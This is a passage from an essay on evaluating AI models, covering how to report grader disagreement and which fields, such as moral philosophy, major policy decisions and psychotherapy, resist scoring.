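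Test makers can also report disagreement among graders instead of averaging their marks. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest keeping all the physicians' marks, so that readers can tell whether a model was wrong or gave an answer that a minority of physicians supported. For the merger, readers would learn more from a report that 55% of economists preferred the model's memo, with separate figures for supporters of each standard, than from a single grade.

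### Fields that none of these methods reaches

In moral philosophy, a grader with a rubric or a panel can assess how well an essay argues that it is sometimes right to lie to a friend. None of the methods can establish whether the conclusion is true, because no event will settle it and a majority of philosophers could be wrong.

Large policy decisions are also hard to score. A government decides once whether to join a currency union or go to war, and nobody sees what the alternative would have led to. Historians can judge the decision later, but they will disagree for some of the same reasons the ministers did. Forecasts can cover some of the questions involved, such as next year's inflation.

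Other work is hard to show to a grader. Psychotherapy, diplomacy and the settlement of a family dispute depend on months of private conversation and on trust between particular people. A transcript would leave out much of what mattered, and the people involved might behave differently if they knew strangers would grade it. Graders could look at later outcomes, such as a patient's recovery or a signed treaty, but these can mislead because patients sometimes get worse despite good therapy and governments sometimes sign bad treaties.
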